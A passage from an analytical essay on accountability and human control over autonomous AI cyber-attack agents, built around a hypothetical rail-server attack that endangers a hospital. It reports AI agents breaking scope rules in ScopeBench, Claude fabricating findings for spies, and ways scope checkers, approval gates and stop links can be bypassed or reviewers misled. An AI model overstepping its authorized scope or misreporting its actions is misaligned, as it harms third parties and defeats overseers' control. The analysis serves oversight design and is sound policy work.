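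War torts would give armies a financial reason to test their agents. But a rich state could treat compensation as a running cost, so they would not ensure that anyone had judged the risk to the hospital. To win compensation, the hospital would also need proof of who had attacked it and a court with jurisdiction.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in an automated system the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's cases was the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Iced-up sensors had caused the autopilot to disconnect, leaving the pilots to handle a confusing situation, yet many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

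Under target-only authorization, the officer who approved the target may be the only person named in the record. If a general ordered the officer to use the agent, and the contractor promised that it avoided civilian systems, punishing only the officer would be unfair and would leave the faulty agent in service.

### Orders to a human hacker

A defender of target-only authorization can point out that commanders have long given human teams a target, such as a server to hack, and left the method to them. Many armies teach this as "mission command", in which superiors state the purpose and trust subordinates to find the means. If naming the target is enough control over a human team, it seems arbitrary to demand more control over an agent.

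The comparison exaggerates the freedom of human hackers, who usually have a list of permitted systems and someone to ask. But even when a team can act as it likes, its members answer for what they do.

Each operator has legal duties that do not depend on the officer. An operator who finds the hospital's records on the storage equipment and locks it anyway may be committing a crime, and an order is no defence if it was manifestly unlawful. The officer and the operator therefore both have a personal reason to protect the hospital, and the operator can see that it would be affected. When an agent does the work, only the officer, who is out of contact, has such a reason.

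A human operator can also refuse an order. A language model can refuse too, but an army would want developers to remove most refusals from an offensive agent. A general who wants to attack a hospital must find operators willing to do it, any of whom might object or tell somebody. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if one copy of an agent will carry out the attack, the others probably will too, and the general can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

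After the operation, investigators can question the operators separately, under oath, and compare their accounts. An agent's account of its own actions is much weaker evidence. Claude fabricated findings for the GTG-1002 spies, which suggests why. Activity logs may be more exact than human memory, but only if they survive. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to destroy themselves, which could destroy their logs too.

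Courts can also punish an operator, which gives other operators a reason to be careful. An army can retrain or withdraw an agent. That may prevent the same harm from happening again, perhaps more reliably than a prison sentence would, but it does not make anyone answer to the victims.

Still, human involvement does not guarantee justice. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Many people had taken part in choosing and attacking the building, which they had mistaken for another one. Investigators could interview them and reconstruct the chain of errors, so the families got an explanation. But the Pentagon charged nobody with a crime, on the grounds that they had not meant to hit a hospital, and the families would have seen little punishment in the administrative discipline it gave 16 people.

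Commanders can leave the method to human hackers partly because those hackers take on responsibility for their decisions. An agent makes decisions without taking on responsibility, so the officer and the people who built and approved the agent keep all of it. They therefore need to know more about the method than they would if people were carrying it out. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices in battle but are not fully responsible for them. A commander who gave a child a rifle and a target and let the child decide how to attack would deserve more blame for the result than one who gave the same order to a trained adult.

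### What legislators can see

In a democracy, the officer's superiors ultimately answer to elected politicians. Secrecy makes it difficult to hold them accountable for any cyber operation, and Deeks (2020) argues in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that autonomy will make it harder. Legislatures in the United States, Britain and France were already losing influence over military action as governments turned from large wars to small operations that the public rarely notices. Troop deployments and requests for new money usually prompt legislative debate, but a cyberattack needs no deployment and little new money.

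Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, is mainly concerned with decisions that could start a war. An autonomous system that answers an intrusion within seconds could push two states towards conflict before any legislator knew there was a dispute. Scale also makes oversight difficult, because no committee could follow the decisions of millions of programs one at a time. Deeks cites a press report on TURBINE, a proposed National Security Agency system for managing "potentially millions of implants" on other people's computers.

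She also expects power to shift within governments. When people plan an operation over several weeks, diplomats, intelligence officials and government lawyers can object. If a defence ministry deploys an agent that acts by itself, those officials may have no say unless they helped write its rules.

American law requires notice to the defence committees within 48 hours after certain sensitive operations, by which time the agent may already have deleted itself. The notice could also be accurate but misleading if it stated that the Army had disabled a military rail server and omitted the hospital, perhaps because nobody in the Army knew about it.

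Legislators therefore have more influence over the rules for agents than over single operations. Deeks wants them to acquire technical expertise and consider laws that limit how governments develop and use autonomous cyber tools. Within governments, she wants civilian policymakers and lawyers from several agencies to help write the rules. Nayak and colleagues go further and would require a legislative vote before a state deployed an agent whose permitted targets included civilian ones. That requirement would cover an agent meant for power grids, but probably not the one in the rail case, whose authorized target is military although its route is not. A law would address the danger better if it also covered the systems an agent may enter on the way to its target.

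### The chain of command and the supplier

The Trump administration assigns accountability through the chain of command. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, defines this chain as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. Under that definition, an agent cannot be part of the chain, which ends with the person who authorized the agent.

The White House memorandum holds commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" only for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. These obligations do not cover harm to a foreign hospital. Another passage requires military AI to operate within applicable law, which would include the laws of war, but does not name anyone to answer for a breach. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim more broadly, as preserving "clear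 lines of accountability". Commanders already answer for their attacks under military law, so the memorandum adds little in the rail case.

Experts disagree about how much the memorandum's language is worth. In his part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, former Pentagon official Horowitz says that making humans in the chain of command responsible is the right approach and continues President Biden's policy. But he warns that it works only if the people enforcing it respect outside checks, and he doubts that many will trust this White House to do so. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the references to constitutional rights as "lip service". The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

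The memorandum is much firmer with suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

These clauses followed a dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February and early March 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label created with spies and saboteurs in mind. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a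 subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out that the department also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against a critic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would probably not have done if it suspected the company of sabotage.

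A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the court's judges had asked in May whether they could second-guess the defence secretary at all. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

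The judges divided over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The statute refers to acts that "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered what the company does but not why. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts. She objected that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would be a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour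 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's limit might not have ruled out an agent like the one in the rail case. The company objected to fully autonomous weapons, which most accounts of the dispute describe as lethal. An agent that halts a timetable on a server that an officer chose need not kill anyone, and it would seem to be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

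The dispute still matters for accountability. The Pentagon has a good argument against letting a supplier interfere during an operation. Voters did not elect the company, its executives are outside the chain of command, and an agent that stopped halfway through an intrusion because of a contract dispute could leave systems broken. If the supplier could intervene, the officer could also blame it for the result. These arguments are weaker against limits that both sides know about before launch, because an army that dislikes the limits can buy another model or build its own.

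Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the dispute is about who controls a system once the military has it and who decides what it may lawfully do. The memorandum gives control to the government, but he thinks it leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits. He would have Congress set them. Congress seems the best choice for rules that apply to every supplier, because a limit in one company's contract stops applying when the Pentagon changes vendors.

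Suppliers also have the role of telling the army what their models do wrong, which Congress cannot easily take over. If a company warned in writing that its agent sometimes broke into third parties' systems to reach a target, a general who deployed it anyway could not later claim that nobody could have foreseen the break-ins. A supplier that fears exclusion from government work may be slower to give that warning.

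## What further controls would add, and what they cost

A supplier's warning is useful only if the army can act on it. The army could put tighter limits in the order, make the agent wait for permission at certain points, keep a way to stop it, or let outsiders read its logs. These controls take time and staff, reduce secrecy, and can all fail.

### Scope limits

Scope limits restrict which systems the agent may enter, which methods it may use, what effects it may cause and how long it may run. The revised order in the rail case consists mostly of such limits. Scope limits help most with predictability, but they also help with proportionality because the officer can weigh the worst permitted outcome before launch.

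Companies that hire hackers to test their defences already set limits like these. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reproduces the instructions for an agent that tested a university's computer science networks. The instructions list twelve ranges of internet addresses, about 8,000 addresses in all, and forbid the agent to touch any others.

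Agents don't always obey such instructions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 hacking tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking the rules. In one, the agent had to recover a code from a restricted helpdesk ticket, but it could read the ticket only by reassigning it to itself, which its instructions prohibited. An obedient agent would have tried the permitted routes and given up. Depending on the model, agents stayed within scope in 34% to 87% of runs. The most obedient model was also one of the two weakest hackers, and completed only 12% of the tasks when it had no limits. Opus 4.8, the most capable model, stayed within scope in 70% of runs.

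These are worst-case figures, since a real operation usually offers some permitted way to reach the goal, and newer models may do better. Caldwell and colleagues found no consistent difference between a casual request and a formal document with numbered rules, which is the result that matters most to the officer. A sternly worded order is therefore a weak safeguard, and they recommend technical barriers as well.

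One such barrier is a separate program that checks each machine the agent finds against the authorized list. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes this as a remedy for "scope creep", in which an agent follows a redirect or looks up a name and ends up on a machine outside the list. If the checker cannot determine whether a machine is authorized, it refers the decision to a person. In the rail case, this could keep the agent off the hospital's server if the army had moved its scheduling program to a backup there.

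The checker works only while the agent's commands pass through it, and a program that the agent starts on the company's console may bypass it. An address list also can't cover everything the officer cares about, because the rail server and the hospital's system have different addresses but share storage. Limits on effects can be bypassed too. Developers can leave out tools for erasing disks, but an agent with an administrator's password can write its own command to erase them.

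Tight limits also make more operations fail. In the earlier example with invented numbers, forbidding the route through the storage host would reduce the expected delay from 5.7 trains to 4.2. Requiring the agent to stop at anything unexpected has a larger effect. If the agent must cross ten listed machines, and each has a 5% chance of having changed since analysts mapped it, about 40% of operations will stop early.

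### Approval gates

At an approval gate, the agent must wait until a person permits the next phase. In the rail case, the officer would learn something important at each one:

| Gate before | What the officer would learn | What the officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | The way in is a civilian technician's laptop | Approve it, ask for another route, or cancel |
| Lateral movement | The company's console also opens the hospital's machines | Restrict the agent to the rail server |
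| Effect | The server and the hospital share storage | Permit a one-day halt and forbid locking the storage |

Gates help most with proportionality, because a person can judge the harm using facts that nobody had at launch. They also make prediction easier, since the officer has to foresee only the next phase. An officer who approved the effect after reading about the hospital would find it hard to deny responsibility for it later.

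A gate that exists only in the agent's instructions is weak. The instructions in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) single out moves into new parts of a network and high-impact actions such as deleting data, and they tell the agent to pause when the scope is unclear. In the experiments, though, the operator sent one message at the start of each session and the agent did everything else without human intervention. A stronger gate would withhold something the agent needs, such as an exploit or a password, until the officer released it.

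The agent's request must also show the officer the whole route. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that in the 2025 Chinese campaign, only the sequence of steps revealed an intrusion. An officer who saw only "log in to management console" would have little reason to object.

### How long approval takes

The 2025 campaign gives a rough idea of the staff that gates require. Anthropic reported about 30 targets and put the human review before exploitation at 2 to 10 minutes. According to VentureBeat, people intervened at four to six decision points "per campaign". If that means per target, then:

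person-hours = targets × decisions per target × minutes per decision ÷ 60

The low estimate is 30 × 4 × 2 ÷ 60, or 4 hours. The high estimate is 30 × 6 × 10 ÷ 60, or 30 hours.

The high estimate may be too low, because reviews of stolen data took up to 20 minutes. If every review took that long, the total would be 60 hours. But VentureBeat also reports that the attackers breached only four organizations, so most operations probably never reached the later gates. With one review for each of the 26 failed operations and six for each of the four successful ones, the total would be about 2 to 8 hours.

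All of these totals are small for an operation that, by VentureBeat's account, did three to six months of work in a day or two. But an army that attacked 1,000 targets a day, with the same four to six decisions per target, would need 17 to 125 reviewers at the gates, working eight-hour shifts. Each would have to understand networks and have the authority to approve an attack.

Waiting for the officer can take longer than the review itself. Six ten-minute reviews would add an hour to a five-hour run like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the Zero Energy range, but an officer who took two hours to answer each request would add twelve hours. During the delay, a password might expire or a defender might notice the intruder. An army can shorten the wait by keeping an officer on duty for the whole operation.

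Gates also require communication, which a defender may detect. Six gates need at least twelve messages, a request and a reply for each. A supervisor who wanted a report every ten minutes would need 36 during a six-hour operation, and their regularity would make them easier to detect. Each request also has to give the officer enough information to judge it, and longer messages are harder to hide. No public data seems to exist on how often such traffic exposes an agent. The officer has to make any remaining decisions before the agent enters a network with no outside connection.

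### Whether people would really decide

Gates achieve little if the officer approves whatever the agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests, though most of these probably concern harmless commands. People also loosen controls as they get used to them. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users give it more freedom.

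Experiments with soldiers are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to decide within seconds whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets could then change their answers after receiving advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. In trials with AI advice where the picture showed everything they needed, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

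Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are that cadets followed its recommendation 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, even though the task was easy. Horowitz also warned that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

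Other studies found that soldiers trusted AI too little, or ignored it. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when the advice came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of what appears to be the same study, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. In simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions.

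The wider evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

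This evidence suggests that officers would resist bad proposals when the stakes are obvious and they can check the facts. It doesn't support the claim that they would approve everything. At a gate in a cyber operation, an officer is more likely to see the stakes than to be able to check the facts. The cadets could look at the aircraft again, but the officer may have only the agent's own description of the storage equipment.

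Fuller explanations might not solve this. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found that more detailed information removed people's reluctance to rely on the AI. This helps if the AI is right, but a persuasive explanation of a mistaken plan could remove the doubt that would have led someone to stop it. An enemy might plant material to produce such an explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

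Reviewers may also get worse as agents improve. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it, and recommends saving people's attention for decisions that require judgement. An army could measure how alert its reviewers are by inserting fake proposals that they ought to reject. Adding one for every twenty real proposals would increase the 30 hours of review to 31.5.

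### A way to stop the agent

A stop mechanism halts a running agent when a person orders it or a preset condition is met. The European Union's AI Act requires a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" for high-risk civilian systems, as Nayak and colleagues note, but does not cover military ones.

The designers of past cyber operations gave little attention to how to stop them. NotPetya had no built-in way to abort. In 2017, WannaCry, ransomware that governments attributed to North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A security researcher slowed its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Nayak and colleagues describe this off switch as an accident, left over from debugging.

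A working stop mechanism mainly helps with proportionality. If the officer learns about the hospital after launch, the army can suspend the attack, as the law requires. The mechanism also helps with accountability, because somebody has to answer for not using it. It only helps if the officer knows something is wrong, so it needs to be combined with reports or gates.

A stop order can also work too slowly. Claude made several requests a second at its busiest in the 2025 campaign. An agent that took two actions a second and checked for a stop order every ten minutes could take 1,200 actions between checks. In the rail case, locking the storage might take only one action. A stop order that arrived afterwards would not unlock it, unless the agent had kept the means to reverse the lock. The agent also needs a safe way to stop, because halting halfway might leave the company's security software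 switched off and its systems exposed to other intruders.

If the link could fail, the designers could make the agent stop whenever it loses contact. The army could then always end the operation, but the enemy could too, by cutting the connection. Where contact is impossible, the best substitute is an expiry time. That would prevent the agent from running for weeks, but it would do little to help the hospital if the agent locked the storage in the first hour.

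### Logs that outsiders can read

Logs help with accountability and make the next operation easier to predict, but they come too late to protect anyone from the operation they record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action an agent takes on a long task, so reviewers need a record of what it did.

That record has to cover more than the result. In the ScopeBench experiment, an automatic check for the secret code proved 227 violations. An AI model that read the full records found another 331, or 59% of the total. In 46 of those 331 cases, the agent had obtained the code by breaking the rules but hadn't submitted it. A report that the rail server stopped for a day would not show what happened to the hospital's storage.

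The AI reviewer's reading cost only $0.23 per record on average in calibration runs. When a human expert checked a sample of 100, the reviewer had missed no violations, but 14 of the 50 runs it flagged contained none. An army could use such a program to choose which operations people should examine closely.

The reviewers should come from outside the unit, since a unit that has just stopped the enemy's trains has little reason to look for problems. They might be military inspectors, lawyers or legislative committee staff, all with security clearances. In the rail case, they would want to know whether the agent had seen the hospital's name before it locked the storage. If it had, the developers would have to explain why it went ahead. If it hadn't, the reviewers would look more closely at the officer's order and the missing map.

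Logs are useful only if they survive. The agent could send them to the army's own servers, which creates more traffic but makes them harder for the agent to alter, or leave them on the enemy's machines, where they might help the enemy prove who attacked. An agent that destroys itself, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to do, should at least send out its logs first.

### The argument from machine speed

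Some people think gates are hopeless because computers will defend networks faster than people can authorize attacks. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, describe defences that isolate a compromised part of a network, undo an intruder's changes and repair the flaw without human help. They cite a reduction of almost 78.5% in repair time, which would cut an hour to about 13 minutes. If an officer takes ten minutes over each request, the way in may have closed before the agent gets an answer. They conclude that meaningful human control is "largely an illusion" in conflicts fought at this speed.

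They are probably right about some defensive decisions. A program that protects a power station may have to cut off an intruder within seconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each move. Its owners can still set limits beforehand, and Wilson and Donnelly themselves propose automatic "circuit breakers".

An attacker usually has more time. In the 2025 campaign, the operators had time to review Claude's work, and its sessions continued over several days. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American infrastructure, kept access to some networks for at least five years. An officer who wants to stop trains tomorrow morning can let the agent find a way in today and review what it found before the attack.

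The argument for requiring permission is stronger once a defender has noticed the agent. A commander could then allow the agent to withdraw without permission, but not to enter another machine or cause an effect. Some attacks would fail as a result, so for an operation that could save many soldiers' lives, a commander might reasonably require permission for fewer steps, provided that the agent had tight limits and analysts had mapped the network.

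### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues try to combine several of these controls in one number. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five questions. How well does the state understand the system? Can it predict the targets? Can it override the system? How much time does it have between seeing an action and the action becoming irreversible? And can somebody audit the system's decisions afterwards? The total is:

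score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The pass mark is 0.70p + 0.28, where p is the probability that the most civilian-looking authorized target really is civilian. The 0.28 comes from the minimum advantage-to-harm ratio of 15. In the main setting p is 0.85, so a system needs 0.875 to pass. For wholly civilian targets p is 1, so it needs 0.98.

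Here is how some versions of the rail operation might score:

| Arrangement | Understanding | Prediction | Override | Time | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Tested agent with tight limits, out of contact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same, with gates, outside logs and a link that may fail | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The same, with a reliable link but no logs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

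Under target-only authorization, the agent scores 0.125 for understanding, half the maximum, because its makers have described what it can do but not how it might behave unexpectedly. It scores the full 0.25 for prediction because the officer named the target. Its total is 0.375, far below 0.875.

The numbers behind this result are poorly supported, although the result itself looks sensible. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative and found no published survey of experts from which to derive them. They also invented a well-governed defensive system as an example of compliance and scored it 0.91. When they asked three copies of a language model to score the same cases, all three gave that system a failing score, between 0.80 and 0.82.

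An arrangement can also have a good total despite failing on one part. The last arrangement in the table passes with no logs, so nobody could reconstruct what the agent did. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would also check each part against its own minimum.

The most serious weakness here is the prediction score, which gives full marks for a complete list of targets even when nobody knows the route or the effect. This assumes that knowing the target is enough to know what the agent will do, which is the point in dispute. If the score also covered the route and the effect, the officer who wrote "neutralize" would get close to zero for prediction, and the total would fall to about 0.125.

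The pass mark has the same flaw. If the officer is 90% sure that the rail server is military, p is 0.1 and the pass mark drops to 0.35. The target-only agent then passes with 0.375, even though it may cut off a hospital on the way. It would still fail the separate minimum for override, so the total adds nothing in this case.

The model is also strict in places. An agent whose link may fail gets at most 0.5 for override, so its total score cannot exceed 0.85, however well the army has tested it. A defender of weapons that nobody can call back would object that armies already use many of them. The five questions are still worth asking before a launch, but an officer would learn more from the separate answers than from their weighted sum.

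### Matching the controls to the operation

Few armies would accept every control for every operation, and they don't need to. Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea of varying human control with the weapon and its setting suits cyber operations well, because engineers can change how much freedom an agent has without building a new one. In *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, Wettstein (2025) built interfaces with a human in, on and out of the loop for a simulated cyber system. He regards the interface as the central means of oversight, though it can do little once an agent is out of contact.

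Civilian companies already vary their controls in this way. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft argues for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. Army Cyber Command's governance board decides which routine tasks its agents may do unsupervised, and could apply the same approach to operations on enemy networks.

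A workable scheme might look like this:

| Operation | Controls to add to the choice of target |
|---|---|
| Copying files from an isolated military network | A list of permitted systems, a time limit and outside review of the logs |
| Halting a program in a shared network that analysts have mapped | The same, plus an enforced list of machines, a reversible effect and an automatic stop |
| Causing lasting damage, or entering a shared network that nobody has mapped | All of these, plus a reliable stop link and gates before exploitation, lateral movement and effect |

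An agent that copies itself would also need a cap on the number of copies and an expiry time in each one.

The categories depend on what the army knows, so a unit in a hurry has a reason not to look closely. The officer in the rail case might have put the operation in the top row, because the order named a military server and nobody had mentioned a hospital. To prevent this, someone outside the unit should choose the category, and an unmapped network should count as shared until analysts show otherwise. If the agent then found a hospital's records in a supposedly military network, it would have to stop until a person had reconsidered the order.
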